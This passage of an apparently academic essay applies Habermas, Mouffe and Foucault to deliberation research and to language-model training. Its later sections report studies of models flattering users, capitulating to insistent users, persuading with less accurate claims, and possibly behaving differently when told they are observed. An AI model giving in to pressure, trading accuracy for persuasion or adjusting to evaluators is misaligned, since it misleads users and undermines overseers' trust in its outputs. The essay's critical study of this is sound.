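| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Men spoke significantly more than women in five of these eight kinds of group, and women did not speak significantly more than men in any. Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke least of all, and the gap closed only when women outnumbered men four to one. Requiring unanimity helped a lone woman, but it also helped a lone man, who talked far more than any of the four women with him. Karpowitz and colleagues think a unanimity rule leads people to believe that every voice counts, and that men in a minority take more advantage of this than women do.

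After the discussion, each participant named the most influential member of the group. Where women were in the minority, a woman got the most votes in 25 percent of the groups under unanimity and 13 percent under majority rule. Under majority rule, no woman who was the only woman in her group got the most votes. People who had talked more got more votes, and differences between men's and women's views on redistribution did not explain the gap.

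The individual figures in the table are rough because there were only six to ten groups of each kind, and all the participants were white. The votes measure only impressions, and Karpowitz and colleagues chose not to study whose preferences prevailed. Someone who speaks for 13 percent of the time may still make the deciding remark.

Even so, the experiment should worry a follower of Habermas. Everybody was free to speak, nobody threatened anyone, and the groups voted in secret. The rule that helped the lone woman did so by giving her a veto. In Foucault's terms, it gave her more power rather than taking power out of the discussion. Habermas can welcome the result, but he can't say that she gained an equal voice because the others set power aside.

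Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, report a similar pattern for interruptions. In groups with few women and majority rule, interruptions of women were more often negative than positive, and the women then seemed less influential to themselves and to others. Positive interruptions were more common than negative ones when there were many women or the group had to decide unanimously. The women's loss of confidence is slight evidence for Allen's view that power affects how speakers judge themselves, though it occurred within a single discussion rather than over a childhood. Polletta and Chen (2011), in *Gender and Public Talk*, argue more broadly that settings such as legislative hearings and radio call-in shows convey whether a man or a woman should sound authoritative there. They say most settings for political talk are masculine by default, but some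 have stereotypically feminine norms.

### Whose opinions move

People who talk more don't necessarily get their way. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Deliberative Polls. Organizers recruit a sample of citizens, usually at random, and send them balanced briefing papers. The citizens discuss a policy in small moderated groups, question experts, and fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after. If the more privileged members dominate, each group's average opinion should move towards those members' initial views.

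In twenty-one of these polls, with 5,736 participants in Britain, the United States and several other places, groups moved towards the starting view of their privileged members slightly less than half the time. The figure was 45 to 49 percent of 2,601 combinations of group and issue, depending on whether privilege meant being male, being better educated, having a higher income or all three. Participants did change their views, by about a fifth of the scale on average, and the privileged and less privileged tended to move towards each other. Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, likewise argues that differences in skill and status do not turn into differences in influence when deliberation is well structured.

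In *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation*, Kim examined talk and influence in an online poll of 664 young Americans, most of them students, in May 2021. Men spoke 34 percent longer than women on the first day and 54 percent longer on the second. White participants and those with more education also spoke longer. People without a college education were much more likely than college students to say nothing on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day spoke longer than the students.

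Yet these advantages in speaking gave people little control over the outcome. Groups moved towards the men's starting view in 55 percent of cases, towards white participants' in 52 percent and towards that of people with more than an associate's degree in 48 percent. The figure for men is slightly above chance, but it counts the same groups several times, so the difference may not mean much. Kim also tested whether people gave way to the most vocal members of their group. Vocal members had a clear overall effect on only two of eight topics, and on one of those, people moved away from their views.

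These results support defenders of deliberation and count against Sanders's suspicion that unequal speech must produce unequal influence. But they come from events whose organizers work hard to limit the effects of privilege, using moderators, briefing papers and anonymous questionnaires. An employee deciding whether to stay late has none of these protections. Kim cites less reassuring findings from other settings. In an unstructured public consultation in sub-Saharan Africa, well-educated group leaders strongly influenced less educated participants, and in a study of juries, jurors of colour changed their minds more often than white jurors did.

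The measure also misses some kinds of power altogether, because comparing the opinions of people in the same room can't reveal an assumption they all share. Suppose the briefing papers for a poll on schools never mention school hours. The bus driver and the lawyer in his group will both fail to consider them, and the omission won't move either one's opinions towards the other's. Mouffe would say that this is how hegemony works.

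Recent work on who takes part at all is more mixed. *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, which covers more than 1,600 people in hundreds of online sessions, finds some inequalities in participation and satisfaction, but its conclusions are cautiously optimistic. Ballangé (2025), in *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, is more worried. She studied the citizens' panels that the European Union convened in 2021 and 2022 for its Conference on the Future of Europe. She argues that large transnational meetings about unfamiliar subjects tend to amplify inequalities of education, gender and background, and that some participants come to think their knowledge doesn't count and withdraw, although nobody has shut them out. Equal speaking time would not solve this problem, which is closer to that of Allen's woman who always takes the minutes than to that of Young's woman from the lay-by.

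### Changing minds on Reddit

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a symbol called a delta to any comment that succeeds. In *The language of opinion change on social media*, Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022) analysed 46,046 posts on social and political subjects and about 3.7 million comments on them, of which 38,165 had earned a delta. They used a program trained on about 9,000 hand-labelled sentences to identify comments that conveyed knowledge, trust, similarity, conflict and power, among other things. Researchers have since also used the forum to study how persuasive language models are.

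Comments that earned a delta had 119 percent higher odds of conveying knowledge than comments that didn't, 80 percent higher odds of conveying similarity between the two people, and 65 percent higher odds of conveying trust. Monti and colleagues take this as support for Habermas, who named shared knowledge, mutual trust and accord as the basis of communicative action.

This is weaker support than it looks, because a delta shows only that a comment persuaded someone. The program would also classify an invented statistic as "knowledge", and the commenter would earn a delta if the reader believed it. Monti and colleagues assume that strategic action has no place in the forum, since its rules ask people to approach each other with a wish to understand. The critics would dispute this assumption, and some people may well comment in order to collect deltas.

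Appeals to power were also more common in successful comments, but this does little to support the critics, because the program uses the label for remarks about power, whether or not the writer has any power over the reader. One example is "The only rights which exist in objective reality are legal rights." Posters who framed their opinion in terms of power were the least likely to change it, and replies in the same terms worked better on them than replies that conveyed knowledge. So which reasons persuade people depends partly on how they already see the matter, much as Mouffe would expect.

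Another result fits Mouffe's theory less well. When both people had taken part in partisan forums, the odds that a comment earned a delta were about two and a half times as high if they came from opposite sides. This is probably partly because allies have less to change each other's minds about. Still, Mouffe compares changing sides to conversion, whereas here thousands of people conceded a point to a stranger in writing, some of them to a political opponent. They had come to the forum asking for arguments, as Monti and colleagues point out, so they may be unusually open to persuasion.

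### Enemies and opponents on X

People who post about politics on X, formerly Twitter, have seldom asked anyone to change their mind. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, October 2026) analyzed more than 17 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023, all on subjects that were trending at the time. The study used a language model to separate two ways of opposing someone. A tweet antagonizes its target if it presents them as an enemy or a threat, or attacks them with contempt. It criticizes them if it objects to what they do or think but accepts them as a legitimate participant.

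About 33 percent of the tweets antagonized someone, and 21 percent expressed criticism. Right-leaning accounts antagonized someone in 49 percent of their tweets and left-leaning accounts in 28 percent. The share of antagonizing tweets also varied by subject, from 64 percent for right-wing extremism to about 15 percent for video games. In a random sample of German tweets from four of the same months, only 18 percent antagonized anyone, so people who judge political talk by what is trending will overestimate its hostility. Users seldom retweeted prominent accounts from the other camp, but when they did, they favoured critical tweets over antagonizing ones.

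The two categories are hard to tell apart. Pournaki and Olbrich labelled 1,000 tweets by hand to check the model, and at first they disagreed with each other about 256 of them. They corrected their estimates for the model's errors, but the main figures are still uncertain by a few percentage points.

Their categories resemble Mouffe's enemies and adversaries, as they acknowledge, but they say they are not measuring her concepts. They point out that antagonism in her sense can exist where nobody has written anything hostile, so she could have kept her view even if they had found hostile language in 3 percent of tweets instead of 33. Her adversaries may also be passionate and rude, whereas the category of criticism covers only calmer disagreement. The figures are more useful for her practical aim of turning enemies into adversaries, because repeating such counts before and after a platform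 changes its rules could help show whether the change worked.

### A cause that never varies

The better studies all make comparisons, whether of majority rule with unanimity, administrators with their earlier selves, or trending topics with a random sample. They find that the influence of power varies considerably between settings, as Fraser's reading of Habermas would predict, since it treats that influence as a matter of degree.

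Such comparisons can't test a claim about what constitutes all discourse. The sun more or less drives all the weather on earth, but comparing rainfall in different towns can't show this, because the sun shines on every one of them. The evidence has to come from physics. If acts of power create every social order, as Mouffe holds, they created both the one in which a lone woman spoke for 13 percent of the time and the one in which she spoke for 18 percent. Mouffe has to support her claim with history and philosophy, and nobody can refute it by finding a group whose members all speak equally.

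Equal speaking time in a group would not prove Habermas right either, because five employees who each talk for a fifth of a meeting may all be saying what they think their manager wants to hear.

The claim that every utterance is a move to get one's way is easier to test, although none of these researchers set out to test it. They could do so with an experiment based on the case of the two teachers who gave parents the same advice. Suppose several hundred people advise strangers on which of two savings accounts to choose, and half of the advisers secretly earn a commission on one of the accounts. Halfway through, all the advisers learn that the account with the commission has a hidden fee. If those without a commission promptly stop recommending it and many of the others keep recommending it, then the two groups were doing different things, even if they had used the same words until then.

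## From power-laden text to the language model: the argument examined

If the advisers in such an experiment wrote their recommendations down, a developer could later add them to a language model's training text. Until the hidden fee was revealed, the honest messages and the paid ones might read exactly alike. Anyone who expects a model to learn either an orientation to understanding or strategy from human text has to explain how it could do so from messages like these.

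### What people have hoped for

*The Ideal Speech Situation as a Tool for AI Ethical Reflection* (2024), a post by Kenneth Myers on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk, proposes using Habermas's presuppositions of argument to align AI systems, that is, to make them act in accordance with human values. Myers wants a system to check its own messages for insincerity, coercion and poor justification, rather than only obey limits imposed from outside. He thinks language models have a head start because they "implicitly develop 'value models'" from the human text they learn from. In the comments, he adds that his approach suits a machine because it is rooted in language use and not in biology, and that a "Habermasian robot" wouldn't kill everyone.

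This hope has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, learning language instills an orientation to understanding, so a model that became good enough at language would already tend to seek agreement through reasons. In the weak form, human text only supplies material, such as examples of people giving reasons and admitting mistakes, which developers have to build on with further training. Myers leans towards the strong form when he stresses language, but his proposal requires only the weak one. He wants developers to add ways of measuring sincerity, warns that models absorb biases along with values, and calls the practical task "nightmarish".

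A later LessWrong post, *Towards A Unified Theory Of Alignment*, assumes the weak form. It describes most current AI systems as instrumentally rational and proposes that developers train them to follow procedural rules, including honesty, non-coercion and a duty to justify decisions. The system would also hold an internal debate among sub-agents representing minorities, future generations and rival ethical theories. Habermas would probably have objected to this internal debate, since he required a real discussion among the people affected. A sub-agent representing night-shift workers might remind a council that it had overlooked them, but the council would still need to ask the workers themselves about the buses.

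Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, also hold the weak form and develop it in more detail. They start from the philosopher of language Paul Grice, who treated conversation as a cooperative activity governed by four maxims: give as much information as the conversation needs, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. The maxims require different things depending on the purpose of the conversation, so they describe different ideals for science, democratic debate and storytelling. They list Habermas's four presuppositions for democratic debate, which they think designers can approximate, and cite Mouffe among his critics.

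Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't expect a model to acquire these ideals from text alone. Designers would have to choose the ideals and train the model to follow them, and in some respects it should not talk as people do. For example, a system that can't remember earlier conversations or help with a broken bicycle probably shouldn't promise to help with one. They also note that what counts as civility in a patriarchal or caste-based society may require some people to humble themselves. They would have models follow the underlying value of respect instead of copying such customs, which partly answers the worry that a model will repeat whatever manners are in its training text.

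David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, comes closest to the strong form in a 2026 conversation published as *Dialogue*. He thinks that at some point between OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the leading models grasped what it means to be good. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. His interlocutor disagrees, saying that models contradict themselves about what would be good policy depending on how someone asks. Dalrymple is talking about goodness, which is broader than communication, and he admits that models still often try to deceive their users. So even he distinguishes between grasping a concept and reliably acting on it, whereas the strong form requires that grasping the concept lead to reliably acting on it.

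### The objection in steps

Someone who thinks that power enters all discourse could argue against the hope as follows:

1. Human text is saturated with power, or is strategic.
2. A model trained to predict text takes over the orientation of that text.
3. So the model takes over strategy or domination, and not an orientation to understanding.

The strong form of the hope has the same structure and the same second premise. Its first premise is that human language is basically oriented to understanding, which leads to the opposite conclusion.

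The conclusion that the objection's first premise supports depends on which version of the saturation claim it relies on. On one version, power affects who gets a hearing. The asylum attendant's note about an agitated patient may survive in a digitized archive, but nobody recorded the patient's remark that the soup had gone bad. A model trained on the archive could reproduce the note, but it would have no text about the soup to learn from. This gap is serious, and there must be many like it. It doesn't make the model strategic, though, because the attendant was sincere and the model would only be repeating what he believed.

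If the premise means that people's motives are mixed, a good illustration is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. *Outlier and collapse* (Zimmer, 2026) describes how 500,000 of its internal emails, released by a federal regulator, became a standard collection for training language software. Some of Enron's staff were deceiving investors, but people in any large office also ask where a meeting is, correct a figure or explain how to fill in a form. A model trained on their emails could learn from both kinds of talk, so the words "and not an orientation to understanding" don't follow.

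The premise is more damaging if it means that power has formed the speakers and their standards. Twenty years of school brochures and parenting columns may take it for granted that a child needs a parent at home in the afternoon. A model can pick up this assumption and repeat it to a mother who drives a bus, even if the writers had no hidden aim. The same body of text may also contain Fraser's essays and a letter asking the school to keep a homework room open until six, but such texts are rarer, and a model that produces likely continuations will tend not to bring them up unless somebody asks. This version of the premise supports a conclusion about domination, because repeating the assumption helps keep an unequal arrangement in place, but it supports no conclusion about strategy.

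All the text would be strategic only if every utterance were a move to get one's way, and none of the main critics plainly claims that.

We can't infer what the text is like from Habermas's view either. He held that lies depend on honest speech, which doesn't mean that honest speech is more common. He could be right even if a collection consisted largely of advertisements. His defenders might answer that a model can't predict how a lie will work without learning how people respond to honest remarks. This is plausible, because to predict that a buyer will raise his offer when he hears of a rival, a model needs some grasp of how people treat such news when they believe it, though a swindler needs that knowledge too.

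### What prediction passes on

Whether the second premise is true depends on how developers train a model. In the first stage, called pretraining, they give it a very large body of text, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and calculates a penalty:

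penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Training then slightly changes the numbers inside the model to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Suppose the text includes a dealer's message that another buyer is coming at four. If the model gives "four" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. These figures are the same whether or not the other buyer exists, because the calculation does not refer to the dealer's aim.

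The aim can still matter indirectly. If the dealer's next message tells a friend that he made the buyer up, a model will predict that message better if it has picked up signs of a bluff. So pretraining may well teach a model a good deal about insincerity. But predicting an aim is different from having it. A fraud investigator who has read thousands of begging letters can often guess the next line without becoming more dishonest herself.

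But the investigator doesn't write the letters, whereas a model uses its predictions to generate text. Given the first half of a fraudulent letter, a model that has only been pretrained will probably write the second half. Given the start of a patient explanation of why 0.3 is more than 0.25, it will probably continue the explanation. It has learned to continue both, and which one it produces depends mostly on the text it is given, so it would be odd to say that it has one settled orientation of either kind.

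This point counts equally against the strong form of the hope. If training a model on swindlers' letters doesn't make it a swindler, then training it on honest letters doesn't make it honest either. A critic of Habermas can't use this point against Myers and then rely on the second premise herself.

A narrower version of the premise seems true. A model trained to predict text picks up its vocabulary, assumptions and habits of argument, because it can reproduce these without having any aim. That is why it so easily reproduces the assumption about parents and homework.

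We could also try to define strategy without mentioning aims. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) call a model's behaviour functionally strategic when it adapts its style to the audience its instructions describe, regardless of what happens inside it. This definition is too broad, because it also covers a doctor who chooses simple words to explain a dose. A stricter definition could use the savings account test and ask whether the system keeps recommending what pays after it has information that the recommendation is bad. We could then ask about a model's orientation without first deciding whether it has intentions.

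Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would reject even that question. On his account, a person who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and others can challenge her, hold her responsible, and stop treating her as entitled to say it. A model produces sentences that people can use, but only people judge whether those sentences are correct and answer for the results. Fenoglio thinks this holds however capable models become, because behaviour alone cannot make a system answerable for what it says. He leaves open whether future institutions could. If he is right, models at present engage in neither communicative nor strategic action in Habermas's full sense, and the hope and the objection both fail. But because his criterion deliberately sets behaviour aside, it doesn't help a traveller who missed the last train because a chatbot invented a timetable find out how often the chatbot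 makes such errors.

### Monti on derivative competence

In *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024), the philosopher Paolo Monti (not the Monti of the Reddit study) examines in detail what Habermas's theory implies for chatbots. He begins with a point in favour of the hope. Habermas used the term "objective mind" for the shared meanings that exist in symbols, partly independently of any one speaker. He thought that objective mind could structure an individual's brain, and he accepted the word "programming" for this, though he rejected the comparison between a mind and an isolated computer. Language models learn from the same store of meanings. But people absorb these meanings by dealing with one another, and in the process they become persons who can answer for what they do, whereas a model learns from the texts without those dealings.

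Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, builds on this with an argument about validity claims. Truth claims depend on a relation to the natural world, rightness claims on relations with other people, and sincerity claims on a relation to the speaker's inner life. Monti thinks chatbots have none of these relations. They can converse impressively, but they have communicative competence only "in a structurally derivative way", because their claims depend on claims that human writers raised in the training text. He adds that communicative agents can question the rules they follow, whereas a chatbot can't contest and revise its developers' ban on a word. He therefore calls chatbots "linguistic machines" and denies that they are communicative agents.

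Suppose the manager has a chatbot ask the employee to stay until eight, and the employee asks whether the client is coming in the morning. If the chatbot has access to the calendar, it can show him the entry, so its claim to truth no longer depends only on what people once wrote in its training text. Many systems can now look things up, run programs and check the results, and Monti gives this too little weight. The chatbot's sincerity is less clear. The employee can see whether it ever uses the report, but consistent conduct may not be enough, because the chatbot may have no inner life to express.

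Monti is most convincing about rightness. The chatbot can cite the rota but never takes a turn on it, so the employee can't say to it what he could say to a colleague: "I stayed on Monday, so you should stay tonight." To dispute the arrangement, he will have to find the manager.

### Domination without a strategy

Monti's second worry is that chatbots can subject their users to value capture, an idea he takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and an institution offers an explicit and usually simpler expression of them that comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, a teacher who wants children to love reading might end up caring about how many pages they finish. Monti thinks chatbots can have this effect without crude simplification, because they adapt their words to each user.

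Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to cut her working hours to look after her father. It talks about boundaries and burnout, but never about duty or gratitude. The advice may be sensible, but after a month of these conversations she describes her situation in the same terms, as do many thousands of others who have asked similar questions. Monti sees a risk here of domination, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. Developers can change the chatbot's vocabulary without having to answer to her.

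Part of Monti's argument works against him. He reports research suggesting that models express different cultural values in different contexts, and says this erratic use of language makes their influence more arbitrary. But Pettit defines interference as arbitrary when it need not track the interests or ideas of the people affected, whether or not it is random. If the chatbot talked about boundaries on Monday and filial duty on Tuesday, it would be less likely to capture anybody's values. Monti's better evidence concerns control. He cites work on how state censorship can affect models through their training text, and on political actors who want models that reflect their own worldviews.

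How close this comes to domination also depends on the woman's alternatives. If she can talk to her sister, or use another chatbot that puts the matter differently, she has considerable room to resist. She would have much less if every chatbot used the same words and she had nobody else to ask.

None of this requires the chatbot to have a strategy. Its developers may not have one either, since they may just have preferred answers that sound caring. The prison psychiatrist was in a similar position. So someone can reject the objection's conclusion about strategy and still worry about power.

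### Training text as power and knowledge

Several writers have applied Foucault's ideas to training text. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, argues against critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without access to their meaning. He grants that models may not understand as people do, but he thinks their training text is much more than word forms, because it preserves a "discursive order" in which genre, position and authority affect what people can say. A model that predicts such text well has learned something about that order. Lakel therefore wants researchers to find out whose positions a model reproduces and whose it suppresses.

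Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, call language models "a new apparatus of power-knowledge", meaning one that produces knowledge and helps to shape the people who rely on it. They point out that English-language and Western writing dominates the training text, and that formally published sources outweigh oral traditions. This is hard to reconcile with Lakel's description of the text as a structurally faithful record of how a civilization sees the world. The asylum archive suggests how both could be partly right. It faithfully records the rule that attendants needn't write down what patients say about soup, and because of that rule it omits what the patients thought.

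Lund and Teel also write that "selectivity is always a form of power". This is true in Foucault's broad sense of the word, but it applies to justified and unjustified selections alike, so developers can't use it to decide which to change. Lund and Teel's example of science is also doubtful. They attribute a model's tendency to follow the scientific consensus to the statistical dominance of peer-reviewed text, but ordinary web pages vastly outnumber journal articles. If a model's answers agree with the journals, its developers have probably contributed to this by giving some sources more weight or through later training.

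*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) concentrates on what companies do deliberately. It compares how they select training data and moderate posts with how the medieval Church controlled doctrine. The comparison is useful as far as both decide what counts as acceptable knowledge, but the Church's penalties were far harsher, since heretics could be burned at the stake, while companies usually close the accounts of people who break their rules. *Digital Governmentality* (Lagdameo, 2025) looks at users and argues that language models quietly shape what people do and what counts for them as true or relevant.

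D'Amato (2025), in *ChatGPT*, applies Foucault to the model instead. He treats alignment as the question of how an ethical subject might emerge in a disciplinary setting, as one might study how a pupil or a recruit is formed. He concludes that current systems lack the capacity for self-reflection that this requires. Monti, who started from Habermas, also found that capacity missing.

These readings support the claim that training text carries standards formed by power. They don't show that models acquire a strategic orientation from that text, and mostly aren't meant to. They also don't show that a model's output is false. A correct answer about a drug dose is still correct if the model learned it from a hospital's handbook.

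### Training after the text

A model that has only been pretrained is not much use as an assistant. If someone gives it a question, it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. In post-training, developers therefore train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. They can also score answers against written principles, or by checking whether a program runs or a sum is right.

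Post-training may matter more than pretraining for the question of orientation. It turns some of the many ways of talking that the model has learned into its usual manner. It also rewards results, which pretraining doesn't do in the same way. A rater may prefer an answer because it explained something well or because it flattered her, and the score is the same either way. So a model might learn to produce answers that look like attempts to reach understanding, but which training has favoured because they win approval. That would closely resemble what Habermas calls latently strategic action. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, conclude that training on human preferences leads models to mirror human patterns of communication, and warn that this may make people easier to influence.

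This danger would exist even if the human text contained no trace of power. If sincere people who treated each other as equals had written every sentence of it, developers could still teach a model to flatter by rewarding it according to the choices of tired or vain raters. They could also take a model trained on Enron's emails and reward it for admitting mistakes. The objection from power is therefore wrong about where strategy comes from, or at least about where it mainly comes from.

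*Towards A Unified Theory Of Alignment* criticizes systems that merely optimize for rewards. But training a system with rewards needn't produce one that merely optimizes for them. Parents use praise and punishment to teach children to tell the truth, and many of those children later tell it even when nobody would catch them lying. Experiments would have to show whether anything similar happens in a model.

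Post-training also gives some people a new kind of power. Theodoros Kouros (2026, *AI & Society*) argues that it turns particular people's judgements of what is helpful or appropriate into fixed standards that apply on a huge scale. Hristova, Magee and Soldatic, in *The problem of alignment*, similarly describe alignment as laying a normative structure over a statistical model. Young's criticism of deliberation applies here. If the raters preferred calm, orderly prose, the woman who gave birth in a lay-by could ask a chatbot to write to the county for her and get a calm, orderly letter about ambulance times in January. The chairman would probably read it and see her point. But he would get no practice in listening to people who shout, and a neighbour who came to the next hearing without such a letter might do even worse than before.

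The asylum attendant did not write down what the patient said about the soup, and it is too late to ask for it now. But a company can still revise the instructions it wrote for raters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want public discussion to help decide which ideals of conversation a model should follow. Mouffe would add that whoever makes the choice should defend it as a political one. Either would require that people outside the company can read the instructions.

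## What experiments on language models show

Researchers have mostly tested models after both pretraining and post-training. If such a model flatters someone or gives her a good reason, we can't tell from that alone which stage is responsible. But the tests do show how models talk to people, and a few help separate the effects of the pretraining text from those of post-training.

### "I understand your perspective"

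Dönmez and Falenska had three models reply to political and social posts on ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. They followed each post with "You have one chance to change my view", and compared the replies with human comments that had earned a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's view. All the posts and comments predated 2016, so no language model had written them.

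Nearly every model reply conveyed trust, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective". Trust was among the rarest features of the successful human comments, which more often conveyed knowledge or similarity between the two people. The odds of a model's reply conveying knowledge were 47 percent lower, and the odds of it conveying similarity were 39 percent lower.

Habermas thought that a speaker can prove her sincerity only by her later actions. The words a model puts at the start of almost every reply are therefore poor evidence that it has understood the post it is answering. Call centres have their staff open with similar sentences, and callers soon stop noticing them. The models also had instructions to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have replied to a poster who only wanted to talk.

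Dönmez and Falenska then showed people 100 posts, each with a successful human comment and a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo, and asked which was more likely to change the poster's mind. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the model's reply in 83 percent of cases. But the judges were guessing how someone else would react. The human comments had changed the posters' minds, while the posters never saw the model's replies. The markers of trust don't explain the preference, since it was about as strong whether the human comment relied on trust or on knowledge.

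### What newer models do when they persuade

GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are now very old, and later studies have used newer models and measured whether people's own opinions change. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Making models larger or tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

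This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Habermas's latently strategic action. The models seemed to be offering reasons, since they persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, but less of that information was true. The models may have run out of well-established facts, as a speaker who has to keep producing facts will, rather than learned to lie. The researchers had also trained or instructed the models to persuade people, so that aim didn't come from the training text alone.

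More recent comparisons suggest that persuasiveness has grown with general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (technical report, February 2026) found that more capable models shifted people's opinions more successfully in conversations on nine controversial topics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least. These results are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, since more capable models have usually had more post-training as well as being trained on more text.

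Most people who consult a chatbot don't ask it to change their minds. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice, using questions from Reddit. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63 percent of 372 human answers to the same questions.

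The figure for models is less alarming than it sounds because it counts appealing to logic as a technique. This was the most common technique, appearing in 69 percent of the models' replies and 23 percent of the human ones. Explaining why 0.3 is more than 0.25 is also an appeal to logic, and Habermas would call that communicative action. The human answers relied more on negative emotions and personal experience, and only they contained threats. So although models learn from text in which people threaten and shame each other, they do much less of this when someone asks them for advice. That counts against the premise that a model simply adopts the orientation of its training text, though a few hundred popular Reddit answers are a poor sample of that text.

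Young would find the same result less comforting. The models sound like the consultant with his slide of average journey times. They can't talk like the woman who gave birth in a lay-by without deceiving their users, because they have no such experiences.

### Debates under five descriptions of the audience

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo tested whether models talk differently when told that someone is watching. In April 2026 they ran 100 ten-round debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious, each between four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The instructions differed only in the description of the audience, which had five versions.

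The main measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

| Audience described to the models | Average rise in the ratio | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers who observe and evaluate | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
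| Unnamed observers who evaluate | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated AI auditor, with no humans watching | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers who do not observe or evaluate | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

The description made a difference overall, but after correction for the number of comparisons, vocabulary differed reliably only between the conditions with researchers who evaluate and researchers who don't. Models told that researchers were evaluating them did not differ reliably from models told that nobody was watching, so the title *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* overstates the finding. The result for message length is firmer, since messages were longer in debates for an audience that wasn't evaluating than in all the others, though only by about 3 percent. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report a second run with almost identical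 averages. The match is closer than one would expect from twenty debates per condition, so a repetition by another group would be more informative.

Even a large change in vocabulary wouldn't show strategic action, since a doctor who explains a dose in simple words also adapts to her listener. We would also need evidence that the models were hiding something from the evaluators or telling them what they wanted to hear. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also examined content and found that the models took the same philosophical positions at much the same level in all five conditions. When the instructions mentioned evaluation, the models used more numbered lists and bold headings. This looks more like tidying up an argument for evaluators than changing it to please them.

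A better test would tell the models which conclusion the evaluators favour. If the models then moved towards that conclusion but gave other reasons when asked, the case for calling their behaviour strategic would be much stronger.

### Giving in to users who insist

There is better evidence that models tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) gives the example of a user who plans to put his whole emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns him that he may need the money when the price has fallen. He answers that it is being too cautious and should just confirm the plan. The model then says that, given his research and confidence, going ahead makes sense.

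Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 exchanges about health, money, politics, work and other matters. In each, the user stated a contested view, then insisted on it or showed displeasure without adding any reason. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 198 exchanges and GPT-4o on 100 of them. The "agreement shift", the share of second replies that moved towards the user's view, was 73 percent for Claude and 81 percent for GPT-4o.

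People outside the research team then judged why the model had changed its position. They counted a revision as principled if the model gave a new argument or raised a value that nobody had considered, and as a capitulation if only the user's pressure explained it. Of Claude's revisions, 18 percent were principled, 49 percent were capitulations, and the rest were mixed. For GPT-4o, 11 percent were principled and 62 percent were capitulations.

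Vishwarupe and colleagues combine these judgements with others in a "repair score":

score = scoping × signalling × repair

Scoping is 1 if the second reply describes its view as one of several reasonable ones, and signalling is 1 if the reply names the conflict with other views or with the evidence. Each is otherwise 0. Repair is 0 for capitulation, 0.5 for a mixed revision, and 1 for a principled revision or for holding firm while naming the conflict. The three scores are multiplied, so a model that firmly and rightly told the man to leave his emergency fund alone would score 0 if it presented this as the only sensible view.

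The average score was 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o, but something is wrong with Claude's figure, because by definition the average can't be higher than the share of second replies with scoping, which Vishwarupe and colleagues give as 11.6 percent. The shares of principled revisions and capitulations are therefore better evidence than the score, but a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards them was not always a mistake. Vishwarupe and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people, many of whom would give in to a friend who kept insisting.

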